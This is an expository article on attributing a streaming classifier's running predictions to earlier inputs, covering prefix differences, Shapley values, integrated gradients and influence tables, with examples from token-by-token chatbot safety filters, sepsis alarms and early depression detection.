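# Explaining a Sequence Classifier's Decision as the Sequence Arrives

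## Classifying a sequence while it is still arriving

A classifier is a program that assigns its input to one of several categories, usually by computing a score or probability for each. Most classifiers need the complete input, such as a whole photograph or a finished document. A streaming classifier makes a new prediction each time another piece of a sequence arrives, so people or software can act on its output before the sequence ends. When it raises an alarm, someone usually needs to know which part of the sequence triggered it. One family of methods gives each earlier piece a number for its share in the prediction. These numbers change along with the prediction as the sequence grows.

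### Three settings

Chatbots send their replies to the user in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, as the model generates them. A safety filter that waits for the end of a reply classifies it only after the user has read it, and holding the reply back until then defeats the purpose of sending it piece by piece. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents a filter that outputs, after every token, the probability that the reply so far is unsafe, so the application can cut the reply off. However, the opening of a reply is often ambiguous. A sentence about what is needed to start synthesising a compound may continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. The filter can therefore make two errors that an ordinary classifier cannot: stopping a reply that would have stayed harmless, or firing only after the harmful part has reached the screen. *PGuard*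 (Alibaba AAIG, 2026) takes the risk scores from the internal states of the chatbot's own model, which avoids running a second model, and sets a separate threshold for each category of risk.

The hospital case concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*, set up a public competition for algorithms that report a risk and a yes-or-no prediction for every hour of a patient's record, using only current and past data. The official competition paper, Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, describes 40 variables per hour: eight vital signs, 26 laboratory values and six demographic facts. Staff updated most vital signs hourly and most laboratory values about once a day, so many hourly values are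 missing. The organisers published the records of 40,336 patients and kept another 24,819 for testing. Their scoring rule gave the highest reward to an alarm six hours before onset. The largest penalty was 2 points for a late or missed prediction and 0.05 for a false alarm, although the organisers warned that false alarms reduce trust in the algorithm. The algorithms ran on old records, and no ward acted on their predictions.

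In the third setting, the sequence is what a person writes online. The 2017 eRisk task asked research groups to read a user's posts in order and detect signs of depression as early as possible. Eight groups entered 30 systems. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez, 2019) reviews them before presenting a new classifier, SS3. Most groups flagged a user as soon as the classifier's output passed a fixed value. One group varied that value with the number of posts processed. Some waited for the full history, which is possible only in a competition, because the history of a person who is still writing is never complete. None of the 30 systems explained its decisions, which Burdisso and colleagues consider a serious gap in a task where a wrong decision can affect somebody's life.

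### Running predictions and alerts

Write the inputs as $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ in order of arrival. The part of the sequence seen so far, $x_{1:t} = (x_1, \dots, x_t)$, is the prefix at step $t$. The classifier $f$ turns each prefix into a running prediction

$$p_t = f(x_{1:t}).$$

In the safety filter the prefix includes the user's request as well as the reply up to the current token, although the filter scores only the reply. To get from a running prediction to a decision, an operator sets a decision threshold $\tau$. In the simplest scheme the alert fires at the first step where the prediction reaches it:

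$$t^* = \min\{t : p_t \ge \tau\}.$$

A single threshold reacts to isolated spikes, so working systems often add a condition. HaloGuard 2.0 fires when one token scores at least 0.975 or when two tokens in a row score at least 0.70, and the verdict then stands for the rest of the reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) uses only a two-in-a-row condition. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a counter that ends the reply once the monitor has found $k$ harmful tokens, whether or not they are consecutive.

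The choice of rule can change which prefix needs explaining. For the invented scores 0.72, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.81, a plain threshold of 0.70 fires at the first token, a counter with the same threshold and $k = 2$ fires at the third, and HaloGuard's rule fires at the fourth. Under the two-in-a-row condition, the alert depends on two running predictions, $p_{t-1}$ and $p_t$, whereas most attribution methods explain one prediction at a time.

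### Why one pass is enough

A model is causal if its output at a position depends only on inputs at or before that position. This is the signal-processing sense of "causal", which implies nothing about causes in the world.

The transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots, becomes causal through a restriction on its central operation. A transformer keeps one vector per position, called a hidden state, and revises all of these vectors layer by layer. In each layer an operation called attention adds to the vector at position $t$ a weighted average of information from other positions. The causal version fixes the weight of every later position at zero. After the first layer, the state at position $t$ thus contains information from $x_1$ to $x_t$ only. The second layer mixes states that all have this property, and so on to the top. A small classification layer applied to the final state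 $h_t$ then yields a prediction for exactly the prefix $x_{1:t}$. In HaloGuard 2.0 it is

$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)_{\text{unsafe}},$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and softmax converts two raw scores, safe and unsafe, into probabilities that add up to one. A single pass over a reply of 500 tokens yields 500 predictions, one for each prefix. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Inference*, build their explanation methods on the same property. In a transformer without the restriction, a new word alters the states of all the earlier words, and the only way to get a prediction for every prefix is to run the model again on each one.

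A recurrent network is causal by construction, because it works through the sequence from left to right and carries a state of fixed size. One version of *PGuard* uses a gated recurrent unit, which updates its state $c_t$ at each token of the reply by

$$c_t = (1 - u_t) \odot c_{t-1} + u_t \odot \hat{c}_t .$$

Here $\hat{c}_t$ is a candidate state computed from the new token and the old state, $u_t$ is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means coordinatewise multiplication. The update keeps the old state in coordinates where $u_t$ is near 0 and replaces it with the candidate where $u_t$ is near 1. Applying a classifier after each update again gives one prediction per position.

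On a live stream, the model carries out its single pass gradually, storing its intermediate results for earlier positions and computing one more position as each token arrives. HaloGuard 2.0 combines 18 recurrent layers with six attention layers. Lenin and colleagues measured 22.6, 22.2 and 22.8 milliseconds per step after 128, 512 and 1,024 reply tokens, so the step hardly slows down as the reply grows. The current prediction therefore takes little computation, but it is a single number based on the whole prefix, and working out how much each input contributed takes further computation.

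### Attribution, baseline and completeness

An attribution is a set of numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_t$, one per input, that measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. A number is positive if the input raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. We can choose what counts as one input. Kariyappa and colleagues allow tokens, words or sentences. In the sepsis data, an input could be a whole hour or a single measurement within it, and using single measurements produces up to 960 numbers for one day.

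A contribution is measured against a baseline, the reference input that stands for "nothing observed". Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2022), in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*, recommend a baseline that gives a neutral prediction, and warn that a different baseline can change the attributions drastically. Image classifiers often use an image of zeros. For text, a special blank token can replace each word. The safety filter has two plausible baselines. The first is the user's request with an empty reply, which means only the words of the reply can receive credit. The second blanks the request as well, so the request also receives a share of the credit. An investigator who suspects that the filter reacts to requests rather than replies needs the second baseline, because the first hides that effect completely.

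Many methods guarantee that the shares add up. This property is completeness, and for a baseline $b$ it reads

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \phi_i = f(x_{1:t}) - f(b).$$

Local accuracy is Haug and colleagues' name for the requirement that the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. If the baseline prediction is 0.1 and the alert fired at 0.9, the attributions must sum to 0.8.

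#### Removing an input

The most direct test is to take one input away and see what happens. The leave-one-out score is the prediction on the whole available sequence minus the prediction with input $i$ removed:

$$\phi_i^{\text{LOO}} = f(x_{1:t}) - f(x_{1:t \setminus i}).$$

Removing an input usually means replacing its value. Feature occlusion, as Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) describe it in *DeltaSHAP*, replaces it with zeros or random noise. The method needs one extra prediction per input and no access to the model's internals. Its weakness is that it tests each input only while all the others are present. If either of two posts is enough to trigger an alert, removing just one doesn't change the prediction, so both score zero.

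#### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, repairs this by testing each input in all possible company. Start from the baseline, add the inputs one at a time in some order, and note how far the prediction moves when input $i$ goes in. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all orders. Grouping together the orders in which the same set $S$ of inputs comes before $i$ gives

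$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,t\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(t - |S| - 1)!}{t!} \left[ f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S) \right],$$

where $x_S$ is the sequence with only the inputs in $S$ present and the rest at baseline. Completeness follows almost at once. Along any one order, the movements lead from the baseline prediction to the full prediction, so they sum to the difference, and averaging over orders leaves the sum unchanged. The price is the number of subsets. Twenty inputs have $2^{20}$ of them, a little over a million, and each further input doubles the count. In practice people sample some of the orders or fit a regression to a sample of subsets, and accept an approximate answer.

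#### Integrated gradients

The third method uses the model's gradients, that is, the rate at which the prediction changes when one input changes slightly. A gradient taken only at the actual input can mislead, because a prediction already close to 1 barely responds to small changes. Integrated gradients therefore follow the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, average the gradient along it, and multiply by the distance covered:

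$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha (x_{1:t} - b)\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

For a word, $x_i$ is the list of numbers the model uses to represent it, and we sum the result over that list. The method is complete because adding up the rate of change along a path gives the total change from one end to the other. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. The method requires access to the model's gradients, which an outside auditor may not have. The points between the two ends are also blends of real text and baseline that no user wrote.

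An invented example shows how the methods differ. Two posts, A and B, together raise a prediction from 0.1 to 0.9. Either post alone is enough to do this in the first classifier, but both are necessary in the second.

| Method | Either post is enough (A, B) | Both posts needed (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Shapley value | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |

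For integrated gradients, the example assumes the smooth functions $0.1 + 0.8(a + b - ab)$ and $0.1 + 0.8ab$, where $a$ and $b$ run from 0 for absent to 1 for present. The leave-one-out scores sum to 0 in one case and 1.6 in the other, though the prediction rose by 0.8 in both. But they distinguish the two classifiers, whereas the complete methods give both the same scores. The first row is the useful one for a moderator who wants to know whether the alert would have happened without post A. The last two rows agree only because the example is symmetrical, and they generally differ on a real network.

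### What an explanation of an alert has to do

When an alert fires at step $t$, someone must learn which earlier inputs caused it. The explanation may use only the prefix $x_{1:t}$, because an attribution computed on a longer record explains a different prediction. For example, a doctor who reviews an evening alarm the next morning also has the night's measurements, but these played no part in the alarm. Here, "caused" means that an input moved the model's score. A laboratory value with a large attribution affected the score, but it may have nothing to do with the patient's illness.

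Kim and colleagues argue that clinicians must understand the reason for an alert before they can trust it, and *Explaining Temporal Effects in Sepsis Prediction* warns that clinicians may ignore accurate predictions that come without a reason. Developers also need to know what a classifier's decisions depend on. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their filter on pairs of replies to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly because its score depended largely on the request. In the training data, 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the request alone was nearly enough to predict the label. The team found the fault using pairs built for the purpose and corrected it before release. An operator looking at a single alert has no such pairs and would need an attribution that covers the request to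 notice the same fault.

Research on explaining models that keep learning from a data stream uses similar terms for a different problem. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) explains such models, for example a credit-scoring model that updates after every new case, by tracking how much each feature reduces the model's error overall. Each observation is a separate example and the model changes from one step to the next, whereas in the three settings above the model stays fixed and a single sequence grows.

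## How an input's influence changes when later inputs arrive

An attribution explains a single prediction, but a streaming classifier makes one at every step. If someone explains all of these predictions, each input receives a new number every time the sequence grows. The influence table arranges the numbers in a triangle. Row $t$ holds the attributions of inputs 1 to $t$ for the prediction at step $t$, and $\phi_{t,i}$ is the share of input $i$ in that prediction:

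$$
\begin{array}{lll}
\phi_{1,1} & & \\
\phi_{2,1} & \phi_{2,2} & \\
\phi_{3,1} & \phi_{3,2} & \phi_{3,3}
\end{array}
$$

Each column is one input's influence trajectory, which records its influence from its arrival onwards. A revision is the change from one row to the next within a column, $r_{t,i} = \phi_{t,i} - \phi_{t-1,i}$. People usually compute only the last row, as a single explanation after the sequence has ended.

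Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024) used the same layout for a model's internal states in *When Only Time Will Tell*. They ran language models afresh on every prefix of a sentence and recorded how each word's state changed. In BERT, where each word's state also depends on later words, the next word had by far the largest effect. In one set of control sentences, it moved a word's state by an average cosine distance of 0.38 (0 means that two vectors point the same way), compared with 0.09 for the second word after it and 0.03 for the seventh. In a causal model, earlier states stay fixed, but a word's attribution can still change. This is because the current prediction comes from the newest position, which may use the word's stored state differently from the position before it.

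*Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023) describes a software library that represents the table with an extra array dimension. For a record of $N$ variables over $T$ steps, the library's temporal methods return an array of size $T \times T \times N$, where one $T$ is the number of input steps and the other is the number of predictions.

### A worked example

A film review arrives in three pieces: "great", "film" and "if you are asleep". A toy classifier starts from a score of 0, and a positive score means a positive review. It adds 2 for "great", 0 for "film" and −1 for "if you are asleep". If "great" and "if you are asleep" are both present, it subtracts another 3, because the ending turns the praise into a joke. The scores after each piece are 2, 2 and −2.

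A piece's Shapley value at step 3 is its average effect on the score over every order in which the pieces can be added. "Film" never changes the score, so only the order of the other two matters. If "great" is added before the ending, it raises the score from 0 to 2, and the ending then lowers it from 2 to −2. If the ending is added first, it lowers the score from 0 to −1, and "great" then lowers it from −1 to −2. Each case makes up half of the orders, so "great" receives $(2 - 1)/2 = 0.5$ and the ending receives $(-4 - 1)/2 = -2.5$.

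| Step | Running score | "great" | "film" | "if you are asleep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | | |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | |
| 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 | −2.5 |

The contributions in each row add up to that row's running score. If the system had labelled the review "positive" after one word, that label would have been based on a contribution of +2 from "great", but in the last row "great" contributes only 0.5. Both figures are correct because they explain predictions made at different points in the review.

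Other attribution methods give other numbers for the same complete review:

| Method | "great" | "film" | "if you are asleep" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2 |
| Prefix difference | 2 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Leave-one-out score | −1 | 0 | −4 | −5 |

The prefix difference is the prediction just after an input arrives minus the prediction just before, and Kariyappa and colleagues use it as an attribution in the simpler of their two methods. For "great" it is +2, the amount the score moved when the word arrived. The leave-one-out score compares the current score with what it would be if the writer had left the word out. Without "great" the review would score −1 instead of −2, so the word now lowers the score by 1. The Shapley value is the word's share of the final score, averaged over all the orders in which the pieces could be added. A moderator who wants to know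 why the early label was positive needs the prefix difference of +2, while a writer who wonders whether deleting "great" would help needs the leave-one-out score of −1.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution has no fixed meaning until its user names five things: the score being explained, what stays fixed, the output, the process that generates it, and the inputs that may receive credit. Nguyen writes about text generators, which also make one prediction per step. In a test on 120 questions, the words a model had already generated received 29% of the attribution for its next word, and the question received 25%. These shares don't show that the question mattered less, because it also shaped the generated words. Similarly, the 0.5 doesn't explain the "positive" label, because it belongs to a different output. The three numbers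 for "great" also differ in what stays fixed. The prefix difference keeps the ending absent, the leave-one-out score keeps it present, and the Shapley value averages over both.

### When a later input revises an earlier one

The −3 in the toy classifier is an interaction, an effect that two inputs have only in combination. Suppose that a model contains no interactions among more than two inputs. Its prediction on a set $S$ of inputs is then

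$$f(x_S) = w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S}} w_{ij},$$

where $w_0$ is the baseline prediction, $w_i$ is the effect of input $i$ alone and $w_{ij}$ is the interaction of $i$ and $j$. When input $i$ goes in, the prediction moves by $w_i$ plus its interactions with the inputs already present. Now take any order together with its reverse. Input $j$ comes before $i$ in exactly one of the two, so on average $i$ collects half of $w_{ij}$. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, use this argument to show that sampling orders in such pairs removes all the sampling error due to pairwise interactions. At step $t$ the Shapley value is therefore

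$$\phi_{t,i} = w_i + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{\substack{j \le t \\ j \ne i}} w_{ij}.$$

When input $t$ arrives, the sum gains one term, and the revision is

$$r_{t,i} = \frac{1}{2} w_{it}.$$

"Great" has an interaction of −3 with the ending, so the ending lowers its score by half that amount, from 2 to 0.5. "Film" interacts with nothing, and its column stays at 0. A leave-one-out score changes by the whole interaction, which takes "great" from 2 to −1. A prefix difference never changes after the input arrives.

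The rule extends to interactions among three or more inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show that an input's Shapley value is the sum of its own effect, half of each of its pairwise interactions, a third of each of its three-way interactions, and so on. When a new input arrives, an earlier input's Shapley value therefore changes by its share of every interaction that includes them both. The rule assumes that removing an input has the same effect as never having received it. Replacing a word with a blank token can violate this assumption, because the model still processes a longer sequence, and some of the change may then come from the added length alone.

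Bordt and von Luxburg also warn that an input can have an attribution of zero although it takes part in several interactions, because interactions with opposite signs can cancel. A trajectory can reveal such interactions. If a post has no effect of its own, an interaction of +3 with the next post and one of −3 with a post a week later, its column is 0, 1.5, then 0 again, but the last row contains only the final 0. If a model has no interactions beyond pairwise ones, the Shapley table determines it completely, apart from the baseline prediction. The interaction between an earlier input and a new one is twice the revision to the earlier input's attribution. The new input's own effect is its attribution minus the sum of the revisions in its row, which for the ending gives $-2.5 + 1.5 = -1$. The last row alone is not enough to determine the model, because many combinations of effects and interactions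 produce the same totals.

#### Models without interactions

In a purely additive model every $w_{ij}$ is zero, so each column is constant, the three methods agree, and the last row contains all the information in the earlier rows. SS3, the text classifier of Burdisso and colleagues, comes close to this case because it adds up scores for individual words.

Even in an additive model, an input's influence can change as later inputs arrive if the weights depend on the input's age. For example, a forecaster might multiply the latest reading by 0.6, the one before it by 0.3 and the next oldest by 0.1, then add the results. *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni, 2022) proves that in this kind of model, an autoregression, a reading's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the baseline, whatever the other readings are. Because the coefficient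 depends on the reading's position in the window, the Shapley value of a reading 10 units above the baseline falls from 6 to 3 to 1 as it ages, even though the readings don't interact.

The choice of score can also cause revisions. Many classifiers add up evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and convert the total into a probability. If two posts each add 2 to log-odds that start at 0, each post's Shapley value on the log-odds scale stays at 2. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 after the first post and to 0.98 after the second, and the first post's Shapley value on the probability scale falls from 0.38 to 0.24 when the second arrives. It falls because the probability had little room left to rise, not because the second post's content bears on the first. An analyst who wants revisions to reflect the content of the sequence should explain the log-odds.

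#### Why transformers revise

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a transformer cannot be an additive model unless its output is constant or depends only on the first token. This is because attention takes a weighted average, with weights that add up to one. If a text repeats one word, the average is the same however often the word occurs, whereas an additive model would add the word's weight each time. The proof leaves out the position markers that real transformers add to their inputs, so the team also trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts whose log-odds were an exact sum of word weights. When they fed these models the word "perfect" repeated several times, the outputs hardly changed as the repetitions increased, and extra layers did not help. A simple fully connected network learned the sum well.

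To describe what transformers do, Leemann and colleagues propose a formula that gives each token a value $v_i$ and an importance $s_i$:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Every new token adds a term to the denominator and so reduces the weight of all the earlier ones. If "great" has a value of 2 and "film" a value of 0, with equal importance, "great" contributes 2 on its own but only 1 once "film" arrives, although "film" is neutral. When up to ten random tokens were removed, this formula predicted the outputs of real models with up to 70% less error than the closest competing method. Users of a transformer should therefore expect revisions at nearly every step, many of them mild dilution unrelated to any change in meaning. The proof does not establish how large the revisions will be on a particular sequence, and it does not apply to recurrent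 networks.

### Accounting for a change in the prediction

The rows of the table are connected by an identity. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, state it for monitors that look only at the latest $W$ time steps, so that the oldest input drops out whenever a new one arrives. For two adjacent steps it reads

$$p_t - p_{t-1} = \phi_{t,t} + \sum_{i=t-W+1}^{t-1} \left(\phi_{t,i} - \phi_{t-1,i}\right) - \phi_{t-1,t-W}.$$

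The change in the prediction equals the attribution of the new input, plus the revisions of the earlier inputs, minus the attribution of the input that has left the window. This follows because, by completeness, each row adds up to its prediction minus the baseline prediction, and the baseline prediction cancels when one row is subtracted from the other.

In the film review, the score falls by 4 at the last step, through the ending's own attribution (−2.5) and the revision of "great" (−1.5). No input drops out, because the classifier keeps the whole prefix. If it kept only the latest two pieces, "great" would drop out as the ending arrived, and the score would fall from 2 to −1. The ending would then have an attribution of −1, "film" would stay at 0, and the departure of "great" would account for the remaining −2. The ending could not revise the attribution of "great", because "great" would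 already have left the window.

Revisions can also occur when the prediction does not change. In the earlier example, either of two posts is enough to raise the classifier's prediction from 0.1 to 0.9. After post A, the Shapley value of A is 0.8. Post B leaves the prediction at 0.9, and the new row is 0.4 for each post. B's 0.4 and A's revision of −0.4 sum to zero, which matches the change in the prediction, so the identity holds. B's prefix difference is 0, and A's leave-one-out score drops to 0. A falling trajectory can mean that later evidence repeats the earlier evidence, as here, or that it contradicts it, as in the film review. The sign of the new input's attribution helps distinguish the two cases. It is positive for post B and negative for "if you are asleep".

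Zhao and colleagues measured this effect of repetition by giving forecasting models two noisy copies of one signal. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, on average leave-one-out scores credited the pair with 50% of its joint value and Shapley values credited it with 104%. At a correlation of 0.20, the results varied too much between runs to distinguish the two methods.

The identity holds for any complete method with a fixed baseline, including integrated gradients, so satisfying it is not evidence that one such method divides the credit better than another. It also requires the baseline prediction to be the same at both steps. The model's output on a prefix of blank tokens may change when the prefix grows by one token, and the identity then needs an extra term for that change. Kim and colleagues' method, SWING, uses recent history instead of a fixed baseline, and its attributions still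 add up to the change in the prediction.

Subtracting one row from another may give meaningless results when the method is not complete. Kim and colleagues tried it on intensive-care records with Dynamask, which learns a mask marking the important measurements and does not divide up the score. They removed the 50 top-ranked measurements one after another and recorded how much the change in the prediction moved. The total was only 0.00014 when they ranked measurements by the subtracted masks, compared with 0.0117 when they applied Dynamask directly to the change. The subtracted masks had therefore largely missed the measurements that mattered to the change.

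### Trajectories or one final weighting

The usual argument against relying on the last row is that it contains hindsight, like a morning review of an evening alarm that uses the night's measurements. In the film review, the last row understates the role of "great" in the early label by a factor of four. Enguehard's library has a tool that prevents hindsight by cutting off the record at each step before running an attribution method. Hindsight can also come from the outcome. *TempShap* scores an input by how much it reduces a forecast's error, which nobody can calculate until the true value is known, so Zhao and colleagues call the method retrospective.

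However, the hindsight argument shows only that the last row is the wrong row for explaining a decision made at step 1. Row 1 is enough to explain that decision, without the rest of the column. Trajectories are useful only to someone who wants to know how an input's influence changed.

In patient monitoring, doctors want to know why a prediction changed. Kim and colleagues point out that a sepsis risk of 50% means improvement in a patient who was at 90%, and possible deterioration in one who was at 10%. In one of their invented cases, a patient's risk rises from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%. An ordinary attribution at the last step highlights the measurements that keep the risk high, but the doctor wants to know what lowered it. In another, the risk rises from 80% to 85% without any new measurements, and the system fills the gaps by repeating old values. An ordinary attribution may highlight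 the repeated values, because models tend to rely on recent inputs. The running predictions show whether the risk is rising or falling, and the revisions to earlier attributions, together with the newest attributions, show which measurements changed it.

Trajectories can also show reversals, depending on the method. The leave-one-out score of "great" changes sign, from 2 to −1, while its Shapley value only shrinks. Madureira and colleagues studied sentences that force readers to reinterpret what they have read, such as "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention". Until "gained" arrives, "the grant" seems to be what the professor noticed. The team treats the interpretation after the last word as correct, which supports using a single final weighting. If a classifier labels the review only when it is complete, the last row explains that decision using all the evidence, and the earlier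 rows explain scores that nobody acted on.

A final weighting is also much easier to read. For a reply of 500 tokens, it contains 500 numbers, while the influence table contains 125,250. Villani and colleagues found even the attributions for windows of ten time steps hard to summarise. Their remedy, event detection, adds up a time step's attributions over every prediction whose window includes it, which is the total of a column in the table. On household electricity data, these totals let them attribute most jumps in the quantity the model was predicting to one particular meter. But a total hides reversals, since an input that counts +2 at one step and −2 at the next totals 0. On a growing prefix, it also gives early inputs more weight because they appear in more rows than late ones. With a fixed window, every input away from the ends of the record appears in the same number of rows.

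One can also compute only some of the rows. In *DynSurvX*, Nguyen and Guilloux (2026) explain survival predictions for patients with liver disease or breast cancer at a few selected times, using only the patient's history up to each time. They argue that explanations should evolve as new data arrive, but that recalculating them in full takes a lot of computation. A few rows suit a doctor who reviews a prognosis at appointments months apart, but not a safety filter, which may act after any token.

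Two rows are usually enough to explain a single alert. The row at the alert explains the score that crossed the threshold. Its difference from the previous row explains why the score crossed at that token and not one token earlier. For an alert at token 500, the two rows contain 999 numbers, but a reviewer can sort the revisions by size and read only the largest. If the filter fires after two consecutive high scores, the same two rows explain both scores.

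## Crediting each input with the change it caused on arrival

The way to explain a running prediction with the least computation is to record how much it changed when each input arrived. A streaming classifier computes the predictions anyway, so each of these prefix differences takes one extra subtraction. Kariyappa and colleagues call this method progressive inference. They also developed a slower version that runs the classifier on several masked copies of the text to approximate Shapley values.

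### Subtracting successive predictions

Progressive inference applies a causal transformer's classification layer at every position, not only at the last, and so obtains all the running predictions $p_1, \dots, p_t$ in a single pass. The score of input $i$ is its prefix difference,

$$d_i = p_i - p_{i-1}.$$

The scores are complete, and the proof takes one line:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} d_i = (p_1 - p_0) + (p_2 - p_1) + \dots + (p_t - p_{t-1}) = p_t - p_0.$$

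When the credits are added up, every prediction between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is the last prediction minus the first. The first prediction, $p_0$, is made before any input arrives and serves as the baseline.

The same cancellation makes it easy to group inputs. A sentence's score is the prediction after its last token minus the prediction before its first, which equals the sum of its token scores. A reviewer can therefore switch between tokens, words and sentences without running the model again. Shapley values generally lack this property, because the value of a sentence treated as one input can differ from the sum of its words' values.

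Kariyappa and colleagues credit each token with the change it causes in the logit of the class they want to explain. Logits are the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, and adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a token raises the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" by 2 each, it is credited with 2 for "unsafe" even though the probability hasn't changed. With log-odds, the credit would be 0.

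Crediting each input with the change it caused is an older idea than progressive inference. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the reward often comes only after a long series of actions, and the program must work out which actions earned it. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to predict the final reward and credited each action with its contribution to the prediction. They considered three ways of measuring that contribution: differences between successive predictions, integrated gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. They preferred the differences because the other two use information from later in the sequence, but they required the network to try to predict the final outcome at every step. Progressive inference can also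 be applied to classifiers that were not trained to do this.

### One order out of many

A Shapley value averages an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. The prefix difference $d_i$ is the term in that average for the order of arrival. In that order, inputs 1 to $i-1$ are already present when input $i$ is added, so its effect is the prediction on the first $i$ inputs minus the prediction on the first $i-1$.

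Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, describe a family of methods that contains both. They let the user choose a weight $w(\pi)$ for every order $\pi$, with the weights adding up to one:

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\big[\,v(\text{inputs up to and including } i) - v(\text{inputs before } i)\,\big],$$

where $v$ is the prediction on a set of inputs and "before" refers to the order $\pi$. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value, and putting all the weight on the order of arrival gives the prefix difference. Four axioms together define the Shapley value, and three of them hold for any choice of weights. One is completeness. Another is linearity, which means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. The third gives zero to an input that never affects the prediction. Prefix differences give up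 only the fourth axiom, symmetry, which requires equal credit for two inputs with interchangeable effects.

The consequences are easiest to see in a model with pairwise interactions. With $w_t$ for the effect of input $t$ alone and $w_{it}$ for its interaction with an earlier input $i$, the prefix difference is

$$d_t = w_t + \sum_{i<t} w_{it}.$$

When two inputs interact, Shapley values split the interaction effect equally between them, whereas this method credits all of it to the later input. If three or more inputs interact, the last to arrive gets all of the interaction effect.

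Suppose that in the phrase "not good", "not" lowers a sentiment score from 0 to −0.5, and "good", which would add 2 on its own, lowers it further to −2. The prefix difference of "good" is −1.5, so a display that prints negative words in red would print "good" in red. The Shapley values are −2.25 for "not" and 0.25 for "good", which is closer to how people read the phrase. The prefix difference does correctly identify when the score fell, so a moderator can use it to find when the text turned negative, but not which word made it negative.

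When two inputs carry the same evidence, the first gets the credit and the second scores about zero. Frye and colleagues observed this in a recurrent network they trained to recognise epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. A seizure usually lasts 30 to 120 seconds, so no part of a recording is systematically more informative than another. Ordinary Shapley values, averaged over the data, varied by less than a factor of ten along the recording. With all the weight on the order of arrival, the values dropped by a factor of roughly 100 after the first 25 steps. The team regards this concentration as an advantage because it shows how little of the signal the model needs. But a neurologist who used the scores to locate the abnormal activity would look only at the beginning of the recording.

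A prefix difference never changes after its input arrives, so each column of the influence table would repeat one number instead of showing a trajectory. The new input's score also includes what a Shapley table would show as revisions to earlier inputs. For "good", the prefix difference of −1.5 is the sum of its own Shapley value of 0.25 and a revision of −1.75 to "not".

Prefix differences also depend on how predictable each input was from the ones before it. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, point out that a calibrated classifier's current probability should equal the average of its possible next values. A fully predictable word then has a prefix difference of zero on the probability scale, however much it matters to the meaning of the text.

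### Running several masked copies

The single-pass version only produces predictions for sets of the form $\{1, 2, \dots, i\}$, so it cannot produce the model's prediction from inputs 1, 4 and 9 alone. The multi-pass version produces such predictions by replacing some inputs with a neutral token, running the model on the altered sequence and again applying the classification layer at every position.

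If the second of six inputs is masked, the predictions at the six positions are based on the input sets $\{1\}$, $\{1\}$ again, $\{1,3\}$, $\{1,3,4\}$, $\{1,3,4,5\}$ and $\{1,3,4,5,6\}$. Game theorists call such sets coalitions. One pass covers five different coalitions, whereas using only the final prediction would cover just the last. With $2n$ masked copies of a text of $n$ inputs, the method collects up to $2n^2$ predictions, including some repeats.

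The next step is Kernel SHAP, a standard technique for estimating Shapley values by regression. It looks for the additive model that best fits the collected predictions:

$$\min_{\phi_0, \dots, \phi_n} \sum_{S} w(S)\Big(p_S - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big)^2,$$

where $p_S$ is the prediction for coalition $S$ and $w(S)$ is its weight. With equal weights, the fitted $\phi_i$ estimate the Shapley values if the coalitions are independent samples from a particular distribution, in which size $s$ has a probability proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$. For six inputs, this means about 26% each for sizes 1 and 5, 16% each for sizes 2 and 4, and 15% for size 3. Very small and very large coalitions are the most common because they come closest to isolating the effect of a single input.

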